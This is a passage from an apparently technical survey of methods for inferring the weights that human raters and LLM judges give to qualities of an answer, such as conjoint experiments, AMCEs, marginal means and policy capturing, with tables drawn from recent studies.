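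The judges also differ in how often they report a difference. For unlabeled advertisements, Gemini-3.1-Pro called the two versions equally helpful in 91.1% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 3.0%. Gemini's answer is reasonable, since the text around the advertisement is identical in both versions. But a regression on each judge's own scores would estimate Gemini's weight on helpfulness from fewer than one pair in ten and GPT-5.4's from nearly all pairs. Even if the two weights were equal, they would describe reactions to different kinds of advantage in helpfulness.

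## Experiments that randomise the attributes

Ai and colleagues put the same advertisement at four points in the same answer, so a consistent preference for one version had to come from the advertisement's position. A conjoint experiment extends this control to several attributes at once by randomising them.

Suppose again that raters like worked examples and are indifferent to length. An answer with an example beats one without 80% of the time, and in all other pairs each answer is equally likely to win. If half of all answers contain an example, an answer with one wins 65% of its comparisons on average, and an answer without one wins 35%. The table compares 100 answers from a log, where examples tend to make answers longer, with 100 answers from an experiment.

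| Kind of answer | Chance of winning | Number in the log | Number in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with an example | 65% | 40 | 25 |
| Long, without an example | 35% | 10 | 25 |
| Short, with an example | 65% | 10 | 25 |
| Short, without an example | 35% | 40 | 25 |
| All long answers | | 59% win | 50% win |
| All short answers | | 41% win | 50% win |

In the log, long answers win 18 percentage points more often than short ones, but only because most of them contain worked examples. In the experiment, worked examples are equally common in long and short answers, so the gap disappears. Unlike a regression on the log, the experiment estimates the effect of length correctly even if nobody thinks to score worked examples.

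### The average marginal component effect

The AMCE has a simple formula. Let Y(long, r) be the average chance that raters choose a long answer whose other attributes are r, taken over all raters and all the competing answers they might see. The AMCE of length is

AMCE = E[Y(long, r) − Y(short, r)]

where E averages over the other attributes in the proportions that the experimenter chose. Randomisation gives long and short answers the same mix of other attributes, so the AMCE equals the share of long answers that raters chose minus the share of short ones. In the example, it is 0 for length and 30 points for worked examples.

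Molitor and colleagues explain that an ordinary linear regression of the choices on the attributes gives the same result. Because the attributes are randomised, the regression does not require preferences to be additive or the noise to follow a logistic distribution.

The AMCE still needs some assumptions. A rater's choice in one pair must not depend on the pairs that came before. People may tire or start comparing across pairs, but a researcher can prevent this with a language model by sending each pair in a separate request. The choice must also not depend on the order of the two options, but LLM judges have position bias. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any attribute, but the bias still shrinks the AMCE. For example, a rater with a weight of 0.5 on brevity has an AMCE of 12.2 points when only length varies. If the rater also has a constant of 2.0 in favour of the first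 answer, the AMCE drops to 5.3 points. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed diagnostic checks for the method's assumptions.

### Why the same preference can give different AMCEs

An AMCE depends on what else varies in the experiment, even when the rater's weights stay the same. Suppose the same rater, whose weight on brevity is still 0.5, has a weight of 4.0 on being right, and a random half of the answers are right. The AMCE of brevity then falls from 12.2 to 6.6 points, because in half of the pairs only one answer is right, and it nearly always wins regardless of length. If 95% of the answers are right, fewer pairs differ in this way and the AMCE is 11.2 points.

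An experimenter who makes half of the answers wrong will therefore understate how much brevity matters on a site where most answers are right. Choosing a realistic proportion of wrong answers helps. Fitting the logistic choice model to the randomised data also helps, because the preference weights it gives don't depend on that proportion if the model is right.

Like a pooled weight, the AMCE averages over people, so it mixes the direction of their preferences with the strength. Suppose 60 of 100 people put a weight of 0.4 on brevity and the other 40 put a weight of −1.5 on it. If only length varies, the AMCE of brevity is −6.8 points even though most people prefer the shorter answer, because the minority's preference is stronger.

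Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this criticism of conjoint experiments on elections, where researchers had often read a positive AMCE as a sign of what the majority wants. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as essential to such studies. The AMCE, averaged over voters, is the change in a candidate's expected vote share, which is sensible for a campaign to measure. The two sides are largely answering different questions. A company that wants more votes on a chatbot leaderboard needs the AMCE, but one that wants to know what most of its users prefer needs estimates for individuals or groups.

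### Marginal means

An AMCE compares one level of an attribute with a baseline level, and the choice of baseline can create or hide a difference between two groups of raters. A marginal mean avoids this because it uses no baseline. It is the share of profiles with a given level that raters choose, averaged over everything else. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, give the AMCE as the difference between two marginal means.

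Suppose an experiment gives answers one of three tones, each equally often.

| Tone | People's marginal mean | Judge's marginal mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 44% | 34% |
| Neutral | 50% | 60% |
| Friendly | 56% | 56% |

People and the judge both choose friendly answers 56% of the time, but they differ over formal and neutral ones. The marginal means show this clearly, whereas the AMCE of a friendly tone depends on the baseline. With formal as the baseline, it is 12 points for people and 22 for the judge, which makes the judge seem to favour friendliness more than people do. With neutral as the baseline, it is 6 points for people and −4 for the judge, which makes the judge seem to favour it less.

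Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley described this problem in 2020 and recommended using marginal means to compare groups. Marginal means still depend on the other attributes in the experiment and, like other percentages, on each rater's scale.

### People and models judging the same stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used AMCEs in *MoCa*, an early comparison of people's and language models' moral and causal judgements. They took 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The question for each story was whether someone or something caused an outcome, or whether an action was morally permissible. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story, 5,150 in all, and two experts marked which factors each story contained, such as whether a harm was avoidable.

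People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event the cause of an outcome if the event was abnormal. The effect was stronger in OpenAI's text-davinci-003 than in people, while several smaller models did not show it. People also found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end. No model showed a clear preference of this kind, though all the models are long out of date.

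These AMCEs are weaker evidence than those from a conjoint experiment because nobody randomised the factors across the whole collection. The original researchers wrote their stories to vary one or a few factors at a time. The 62 moral stories come from only four papers, so a factor's apparent effect may partly come from other features of the stories in which it appears.

A small check by Nie and colleagues also suggests that some models did not understand the stories. They asked four models to explain ten of their mistaken answers on each task. One of the smaller models, text-curie-001, misstated the facts in eight of its ten causal stories, while GPT-4 did so in none. A small AMCE for text-curie-001 may therefore mean that the model missed the factor. The same AMCE for GPT-4 would be better evidence that the model gave the factor little weight.

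### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Hung and colleagues tested whether models can replace people in conjoint experiments on political questions such as immigration and climate agreements. They used five older or cheaper models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to repeat 13 experimental set-ups from six published studies. For each human respondent, they gave the model that person's demographic details and the same profiles to choose between.

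The models reproduced the direction of effects fairly well. The share of AMCEs with the same sign as people's usually reached or came close to the researchers' threshold of 70%. The models were less accurate about the size of effects, and their typical error was often more than 5 points, the size of the median AMCE in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. None of the models met the standard for predicting individual respondents' choices. Changing the model often moved the estimates by more than sampling error could explain, while changing the temperature had much less effect.

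Some of the good results come from a very easy test. For each attribute, Hung and colleagues compared how often its levels appeared in the profiles that people chose and in those that models chose. A model passed if the average Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was below 0.3, and all five models passed in all 13 set-ups. But if people choose one level of a two-level attribute 80% of the time, a program that chooses at random would also pass, with a distance of only 0.23.

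The six studies are also well known, so the models may have seen their results in training, which would make them look better than they would on a new question. Because each model was playing a particular person, these experiments measure how well it can imitate people. They don't show which attributes it would favour as a judge.

### Turning choices into a rate of exchange

Boresta and colleagues used models' choices to estimate how many opening hours a hospital should trade for a reduction in waiting time. Their 11 configurations of an emergency department form 55 pairs. They estimated the weights from 24 pairs in both orders and kept the other 31 for testing. If θ_w is the coefficient on waiting time and θ_c the coefficient on opening hours, the weight on waiting time is

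λ = θ_w / (θ_w + θ_c)

The scale cancels from this ratio, but the ratio still depends on the units of each attribute. One unit of waiting is 15 minutes and one unit of opening is 63 hours a week, so a hospital would find λ hard to interpret without converting it. The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how many weekly opening hours are worth one minute of waiting.

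| Role given to the model | λ | 95% interval | Hours per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.75 | 0.71–1.00 | 12.6 |
| Physician | 0.72 | 0.67–1.00 | 10.8 |
| Operations staff | 0.64 | 0.58–0.80 | 7.5 |

The intervals overlap, though the order looks plausible, since one would expect patients to care most about waiting. For the patient and the physician, the intervals reach 1.00, which would mean that opening hours carried no weight. The model also chose the first option in 82% of the test comparisons as a patient or physician and in 69% as operations staff.

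The researchers showed every pair in both orders but did not randomise the attributes. In every pair, the configuration with less waiting also has longer opening hours, so the two coefficients can be separated only because the size of the trade-off varies between pairs. The researchers chose many of the 24 pairs to cover a wide range of trade-offs, which makes the separation easier. Pairs that differed only in waiting time would have measured its coefficient more directly.

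As a check, Boresta and colleagues added five pairs in which one option was better in both respects. The 27B model chose the better option in all ten comparisons for each role, but the 9B model chose it in only seven to nine. The larger model could evidently compare the numbers, yet position still had a large influence when the choice was hard.

### Testing weights on minimal pairs

Blumer and colleagues studied preferences with no obvious right answer, such as which of two baby names or numbers a model prefers. They paired the items at random but did not randomise their attributes. The names are real, so features such as length, vowels and popularity vary together, as they do in any list of names.

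The regression weights nevertheless predicted win rates well in the minimal pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5 and 8 points. Names that were more popular among babies born in 2020 had win rates 25 to 36 points above 50%.

Multiples of 10 show how misleading raw win rates can be. In the random pairs, they won between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, which suggests indifference or dislike. In the minimal pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised a number's chance of winning by 31 to 35 percentage points. Multiples of 10 are never prime and tend to have small digit sums, while the models generally favoured primes and large digit sums. These features may have offset a preference for round numbers in the random pairs, but it is not clear that they could offset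 one this large.

The effects also depended on the wording of the question. Most of the 50 wordings were close paraphrases of "which do you prefer?". When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. If the experiment had used only that wording, this would have looked like a general preference, so researchers who randomise attributes should vary the wording as well. The study had no human raters, so it cannot show whether people have similar preferences.

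### Why written answers are hard to randomise

A researcher can change one line on a candidate's profile without touching the rest, but editing an answer's tone may also change its length or accuracy. Suppose a person has weights of 0.3 on politeness and 0.5 on brevity, and a researcher edits answers to make them more polite. If the edit also makes the answer noticeably longer in 60% of cases, the polite version wins 45.0% of those comparisons and 57.4% of the others, or 50.0% overall, so the person appears indifferent to politeness. This result correctly measures the effect of the edit, which is useful to someone who plans to make it, but it does not measure the weight on politeness.

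Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had human readers check whether each edit had its intended effect. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more forceful, for example by removing "may". Control edits changed the formatting, style, word order or length and were intended to leave the claim unchanged. Three annotators compared the two versions of all 478 sentences without knowing which was edited.

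Of 288 edits meant to change the claim, 246 had the intended effect according to most annotators, but only 96 of 190 control edits were usable. Changes to formatting, style and word order nearly always worked. The researchers dropped every edit that changed length because the annotators disagreed too often about whether these edits also changed the claim.

The length edits failed for two reasons. First, the language model that wrote them had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In the first batch, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of the 46 padded sentences. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%. Second, agreement between annotators remained low even after the filter. One annotator thought that explaining a term more precisely changed what the sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did. Even careful editors may be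 unable to vary length alone, because readers don't always agree on what counts as the same content.

Seven judges then graded the sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that each judge changed its verdict on no more than 10% of the control edits. With this cut-off, the judges changed their verdicts on average on 5.5% of the control edits and 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the edits that changed the claim, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, on 9%.

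The judges noticed 38% of changes of scope but only 26% of changes of force. The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges, with an interval of 5 to 19 points. They were especially likely to miss the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed only 21% of verdicts. They had been asked to assess exactly this criterion, so they most likely did not notice the changes or thought them too small to matter. The strict cut-off also contributes, because a judge may lower a grade slightly without changing its verdict.

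### Crossing content with style

Some benchmarks for reward models try to control length by restricting which answers they include. RewardBench, for example, limits how often the better answer can be the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that the better answer was longer in only 40.3% of RewardBench's pairs, so the restriction reversed the link between length and quality instead of removing it. Always picking the shorter answer gives the right result 59.7% of the time.

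RM-Bench comes closer to a conjoint experiment by presenting both answers in each pair at three levels of style, so good and bad content appear in every style. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the better answer from surface features alone. It was right on 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 62.4% of RewardBench pairs and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

A full conjoint experiment on written answers would extend this design to several qualities and show the same versions to people and judges. Four attributes with two levels each require 16 versions of every answer. If each edit succeeds 85% of the time, as the edits to claims did, and failures are independent, only 52% of versions that need four edits will be correct. It would be better to rewrite the failed versions until every combination is equally common than to discard them. If editors often fail to make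 an answer both detailed and short, for example, discarding those versions would bring back the correlation between detail and length that the experiment was meant to remove.

### How many attributes to include

An attribute's effect tends to get smaller as an experiment includes more attributes. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, pooled 67 experiments on how a candidate's gender affects voters' choices and found that gender had a smaller effect when profiles had more attributes. They also ran their own experiment with 1,200 American respondents, who saw profiles with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes. The effect again declined, but the trend is uncertain because there were only five groups, and the group with eight attributes did not fit it.

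Fu and Li attribute the decline to attention. People who see only age and gender have nothing else to base a choice on, so both matter more than in a real election. In their model, the weights on everything a person considers add up to one. If the attributes in an experiment carry a total weight of S in real life, the experiment multiplies each effect by 1/S. Attributes that carry 40% of the real weight would have effects 2.5 times too large. The ratios between the effects would still be right, unless an unusually large contrast on one attribute draws attention away from the others. Fu and Li show that an effect can change sign in that case.

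Part of the decline would happen even if attention did not change. As the example with brevity and correctness showed, an AMCE shrinks when other attributes also affect the choice. Adding eight two-level attributes with weights of 0.5 would reduce a small AMCE by about 17%, even for a rater who gives every attribute full attention. Fitting a logistic choice model to each group would help to separate the two explanations, because a change in attention should alter the weights, while adding attributes should not by itself.

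If either explanation is right, an experiment that describes AI answers on cards listing only length, tone and the use of sources will probably overstate the effect each has in a full answer, where readers have much more to consider.

### When to stop collecting choices

An experiment needs many comparisons to detect a typical effect. For a two-level attribute, where about half of the pairs differ on it, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an AMCE of 5 points at the 5% level. Researchers rarely know the effect size in advance, so they may be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the effect is significant.

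Repeating an ordinary significance test as responses arrive produces many false findings. Molitor and colleagues simulated experiments in which no attribute had any effect. They tested one attribute at 100 respondents and again after every 10 more, up to 2,500. The test was significant at some point in about 35% of the experiments, instead of the intended 5%.

The proposed test remains valid however often a researcher checks the results. It uses a running measure of evidence, and the researcher can stop as soon as that measure reaches 20. If there is no effect, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee is approximate in small samples, but the rate of false findings stayed below 5% in the simulations. For moderate effects and sample sizes, at least half of the simulated experiments often stopped early, and the average reduction was often more than 25% of the planned sample.

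The savings would matter more with human respondents than with language-model judges, whose verdicts usually cost less. The test also has to use the number of independent units, which are respondents in a survey and questions when there is a single judge.

Being able to stop an experiment at any time requires wider intervals. Molitor and colleagues applied the method to an existing experiment in which 18,021 people in 15 European countries chose between asylum seekers with nine randomised attributes. The test detected an effect of the reason for migrating after about 400 respondents and an effect of coming from Syria after about 5,800. With the full sample, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 AMCEs, and the wider intervals did so for 20.

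## Stated importance compared with inferred weights

A regression needs hundreds of verdicts to estimate even a few weights. Asking raters how much each criterion matters to them would be simpler, if their answers were accurate. Psychologists have long tested such answers with a method called policy capturing. The researcher gives an expert many cases described by the same cues, such as test scores, and regresses the expert's judgements on those cues. The researcher can then compare the fitted weights with the expert's own account. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), who call the method judgment analysis, describe it as a way to bring out the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgements.

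### What experts know about their own weights

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divide 100 points among the nine according to how much each had counted. One judge's points closely matched the weights inferred from the ratings by regression. Another judge's points differed substantially from the regression weights on three of the nine, although the regression predicted this judge's ratings better (a correlation of 0.95, against 0.83 for the first judge). A formula can therefore reproduce someone's judgements very well even if that person describes them poorly.

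A psychologist who rated sociability told the researchers that some test scores mattered only in combination. Hoffman's model with those combinations fitted slightly worse than a plain weighted sum (0.88 against 0.91). The psychologist had also given the combinations more points than they received in the regression. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one person.

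Hoffman called regression models of judgement "paramorphic" because they can predict a person's judgements without showing how the person reached them. He took the term from mineralogy, where two minerals, such as calcite and aragonite, can have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

In their 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew attention to serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights. John and Edwards (1978) replied in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* that this conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. The studies they reviewed gave mixed results. In one, stockbrokers and students evaluated shares on eight attributes. The average stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.79 for the students but only 0.34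 for the brokers. The researchers attributed the difference to the students having only recently learned the task, while the brokers evaluated shares more or less automatically.

### Objections to the comparison

Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge comes from how researchers measured importance. Hoffman's index for a cue is βr/R², where β is the cue's standardised regression coefficient, r is its correlation with the judgements and R² is the share of variance the regression explains. If the cues are uncorrelated, r equals β, so the index is proportional to β².

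Squaring increases the largest weight's share of the total. The person in the running example has weights of 1.0 for correctness, 0.4 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity, which are 53%, 21% and 26% of the total. If the criterion scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the squared weights give 71%, 11% and 18%. A person who divided 100 points as 53, 21 and 26 would be reporting their weights accurately, but would seem to understate correctness and overstate clarity and brevity when compared with the squared weights. John and Edwards describe this pattern in a study of two stockbrokers. The stockbrokers' points agreed closely with a measure based on the size of each effect, but were more even than a measure based on squares.

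The choice of importance index also matters when cues are correlated, because different indices then often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression coefficient, which gives the expected change in the rating for each one-unit increase in the cue. Preference weights are also raw coefficients, but on the log-odds scale.

A more practical test is whether stated weights predict a person's judgements. In a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart, which John and Edwards summarise, people evaluated applicants for financial aid and for graduate school, and stated their weights in seven ways. The table shows what share of the variance in their evaluations each set of weights explained. The regression figures are corrected for overfitting.

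| Weights | Financial aid (3 attributes) | Graduate school (7 attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Stated | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Fitted | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Stated weights achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over equal weights in the first task and half in the second. Outside the laboratory, they can do better than weights fitted by regression. For 18 of the 30 job seekers in one study, stated weights gave the highest rank to the job the person later took, while regression weights did so for nine.

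Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare two models, one that the researcher infers from the judgements and one that the judge describes. A mismatch can therefore come from an error in either. The 100-point task also assumes that the judge adds up weighted cues. In Rakow's commentary, many people who made triage decisions described rules that don't work this way, such as looking at one cue only if another raises concern, so asking them for fixed weights forces them to misreport their policy.

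Slaughter and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates for Predicting Job Choice*, found that stated weights predicted later choices better than regression weights under a rule that lets strengths offset weaknesses. Regression weights did better under a rule that does not. The logistic choice model lets strengths offset weaknesses.

Asking people to recognise their own policy means they don't have to assign points to criteria, but it may not be a sensitive test. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their decisions.

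### Asking a language model for weights

Developers who grade answers against a rubric often need weights before they have any verdicts to fit. The usual approach is to show a language model the whole rubric and ask for a number or an importance level for each criterion. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, argue that models struggle to weigh every criterion at once, and ask for comparisons between two criteria instead. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

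1. The model sees the user's question, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria, but no answers. It picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither.
2. The model makes each comparison twice, with the criteria in both orders. A criterion counts as more important only if it wins both times.
3. The results fill a matrix A. The entry a_ij is α if criterion i is more important than j, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 otherwise. The researchers choose α, which must be greater than 1.
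4. The weights are the principal eigenvector of A, which is the solution of Aw = λw with the largest λ, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
5. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model makes them again after reading its earlier answers and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

The eigenvector is a natural choice because each entry should ideally equal the ratio of two weights, w_i/w_j. Multiplying row i of such a matrix by the weights gives

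Σ_j (w_i/w_j) w_j = K w_i

where K is the number of criteria. The true weights are therefore an eigenvector with λ = K. If no set of weights fits every entry, λ is larger than K, and (λ − K)/(K − 1) measures the inconsistency.

Suppose the model ranks correctness above clarity and brevity, and clarity above brevity. With α = 2, the matrix is:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
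| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Brevity | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The principal eigenvector gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, with λ = 3.05 and an inconsistency of 0.03. The fit is imperfect even though the ranking makes sense. If correctness is worth twice as much as clarity, and clarity twice as much as brevity, correctness should be worth four times as much as brevity, but the matrix has a 2 there. The weights give a ratio of 2.5, between those two values. If the model had ranked brevity above correctness, the three comparisons would form a circle, all the weights would be one third, and the inconsistency would be 0.25.

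The model's comparisons determine only the order of the criteria, and α determines how far apart the weights are. With α = 4, the same comparisons give weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. An answer that meets only the correctness criterion loses to one that meets only the other two by 0.49 to 0.51 when α is 2, but wins by 0.64 to 0.36 when α is 4. The matrix is also the same whether a model rates correctness as slightly or vastly more important than clarity. Only the order of these weights can therefore be compared with the order of preference weights.

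### How much the stated weights helped

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of paired answers. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite decided whether each answer met each criterion. The table shows how often the benchmark's preferred answer had the higher weighted score.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested all at once | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
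| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Weights requested all at once gained an average of only 0.2 percentage points over equal weights, while weights from comparisons gained 2.6. The researchers chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have increased the gains a little. However, every value of α they tested from 2 upwards beat the strongest competing method on average across four of the benchmarks.

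Some of the gain probably comes from no longer counting the same quality several times, rather than from better judgements of importance. A competing method that gives less weight to overlapping criteria, without considering importance, gained 1.7 points on average. The prompt for comparing criteria also includes an instruction to rank duplicate and vague criteria lower.

Small gains are unsurprising because replacing one judge's weights with another's also had little effect in JudgeProfile. John and Edwards explain that almost any positive weights produce similar rankings when attributes are positively correlated. Weights matter much more when each option has an advantage the other lacks, as in the leap-year example.

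On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect factual and logical correctness, the choice of scorer affected accuracy much more than the weights did. With equal weights, accuracy was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. Replacing the equal weights with weights from comparisons raised these figures by 1.8 and 2.8 points.

### Better weights or better criterion scores

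In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in people's preferences between computer programs. They tested several rubric methods on 3,785 pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. People could prefer either program or call a tie, and always choosing the first program would have matched their choice 45.0% of the time.

| Rubric method | How the judge scored each criterion | How the scores became a verdict | Accuracy |
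|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Each program separately | Equal weights | 47.5% |
| Basic | Each program separately | LLM-assigned weights | 49.6% |
| Recursive | Each program separately | Equal weights | 51.6% |
| Recursive | Each program separately | LLM-assigned weights | 55.0% |
| Recursive | Each program separately | Final LLM judge | 53.3% |
| Recursive | Both programs together | Final LLM judge | 61.8% |
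| No rubric | – | Single verdict | 60.4% |

The recursive method breaks broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that are redundant or unsuitable. The increase from 47.5% to 61.8% therefore reflects different criteria, a final judge instead of a weighted sum, and direct comparison on each criterion. The cleanest estimate of the effect of direct comparison is 8.5 points, the difference between the two recursive methods with a final judge. The difference is 10.6 points when the prompts for separate scoring are worded differently. Using LLM-assigned weights instead of equal weights added only 2 to 3 points.

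Scoring each option separately loses information that no weight can restore. Suppose two web pages both have a working menu, but one menu is much easier to use. A judge that answers yes or no for each page gives both a yes, so the criterion adds nothing to the difference between their scores, whatever its weight. A judge comparing the pages directly can record which menu is better.

Comparing the programs directly also introduces position bias. The judge favoured the first program on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%. After the researchers removed verdicts that changed with the programs' order, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

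Even with direct comparisons, the recursive rubric was only 1.4 points more accurate than the single verdict, so most of its improvement over separate scoring recovered accuracy that separate scoring had lost. The full CriterAlign method reached 66.3%, partly because it adds written guidance based on earlier disagreements between people and the judge.

### Weights that people can read and edit

Stated and fitted weights can also be combined. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) fit weights to a person's choices, express them in plain language and let the person correct them. A language model first reads pairs of options, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each. It condenses these reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity, and compares options on each dimension. A regression then finds the direction in the options'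 embeddings that best matches each dimension.

After every choice, the person sees statements about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most. For films, each statement uses one of five levels, from wanting to skip a quality to loving it. In one version of the experiment, people kept or removed each statement, and in another they could change its level. The model averages this feedback into a set of stated weights, θ̄, and fits the final weights θ by minimising

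−log-likelihood of the choices + (λ/2) Σ θ_k² + (μ/2) Σ (θ_k − θ̄_k)²

The first penalty is the ordinary ridge penalty. The second pulls the weights towards what the person said, and μ sets how strongly.

The researchers tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fit.

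| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback from keeping or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback from changing levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions also predicted choices at least about as well as an equal number of unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between options, so describing the model in words reduced accuracy little or not at all. This is good evidence that the dimensions are useful, but weaker evidence that each name means the same to readers as it does in the model, because the names depend on a language model's comparisons and on a regression that only approximates those comparisons.

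Feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the regression had little other data. As choices accumulated, the models with and without feedback became about equally accurate.

In every condition, people preferred the summaries that used their feedback, even when keeping or removing statements about films had not improved accuracy. They may have liked these summaries partly because they recognised their own edits. The experiment gave the feedback more influence on the summaries than turned out to be best for prediction, which would have strengthened this effect. Whether people endorse a description of their preferences is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

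Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot answers, but did not test the results with people. The 15 dimensions, which include conciseness, structure and clarity, captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for the ten film dimensions. They could still predict choices well, because readers may ignore most of the variation. But they also overlapped more than the film dimensions, which would make it harder to tell whether a reader values clarity or structure.

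### Checking a judge's stated weights against its verdicts

These experiments measure how well stated weights match benchmark labels or people's choices, not whether an LLM judge's stated weights match its own verdicts. The CriterAlign figures address that question indirectly. A single verdict was right on 60.4% of pairs and the basic rubric with LLM-assigned weights on 49.6%, so the two must have differed on at least 10.8% of pairs. Poor weights could explain this, but so could the yes-or-no scores. The work on schematic adherence has the same difficulty separating a judge's weights from its scores.

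A researcher could test this directly by asking a judge to divide 100 points among the criteria, then comparing the points with weights fitted to its verdicts. The judge in the earlier example had fitted weights of 2.0 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and −0.3 for brevity. If it assigns them 60, 30 and 10 points, its stated ratio of correctness to clarity is 2 to 1, close to the fitted ratio of 2.5 to 1. But the points cannot be negative, so they cannot express its preference for longer answers. The researcher should therefore first ask which direction the judge favours on each criterion. Because the points always total 100, the test compares only relative weights and would not penalise a judge for choosing inconsistently. The researcher could then check how well the stated, fitted and equal weights each predict new verdicts.

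The wording of the question also matters. Hoffman asked judges how much each cue had counted, whereas Yang and colleagues asked which criterion should carry more weight. A judge might rightly say that correctness should come first and still choose the longer answer. It would then have failed to follow a standard, but it would not have misreported its own behaviour. To test self-knowledge, researchers need to ask what the judge tends to choose. A model that receives each pair in a separate request has no record of its past verdicts unless the researcher includes them in the prompt.

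## Tests by prediction and by intervention

Weights fitted to a rater's verdicts should at least predict verdicts that the researcher left out of the fit. If they do no better than guessing, they don't describe the rater. But good predictions are only weak evidence for the individual weights, because very different weights often predict the same choices.

The person in the running example has weights of 1.0 for correctness, 0.5 for brevity and 0.4 for clarity. Suppose a researcher wrongly estimates them as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which reverses their order of importance. The next table covers the case where the two answers always differ on all three criteria and every combination of advantages is equally common.

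| The more correct answer is also | Chance the person picks it | Prediction from the true weights | Prediction from the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer and briefer | 87.0% | Wins | Wins |
| Briefer but less clear | 75.0% | Wins | Wins |
| Clearer but longer | 71.1% | Wins | Wins |
| Less clear and longer | 52.5% | Wins | Loses |

The true weights correctly predict 71.4% of the person's choices, and the wrong weights correctly predict 70.2%. Their predictions differ only in the last row, where the person is almost equally likely to choose either option. A researcher would need about 12,500 held-out pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy. Equal weights make the same predictions as the wrong weights, so their accuracy would also be 70.2%.

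Predicted probabilities distinguish the two sets of weights with far fewer held-out pairs than accuracy does. When the more correct answer is briefer but less clear, both sets favour it, but the true weights give it a 75% chance of winning and the wrong weights give it 55%. With only 100 held-out pairs, the true weights would assign the recorded choices a higher probability than the wrong weights about 95% of the time. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which answer each model favours.

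### Why the exact weights matter so little for prediction

The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that different weighted sums of the same variables tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If the correlation between X and Y is r, the correlation between the sums is

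(4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r)

This is 0.98 when r is 0.8, the correlation between clarity and brevity in an earlier example, but only 0.50 when r is −0.5.

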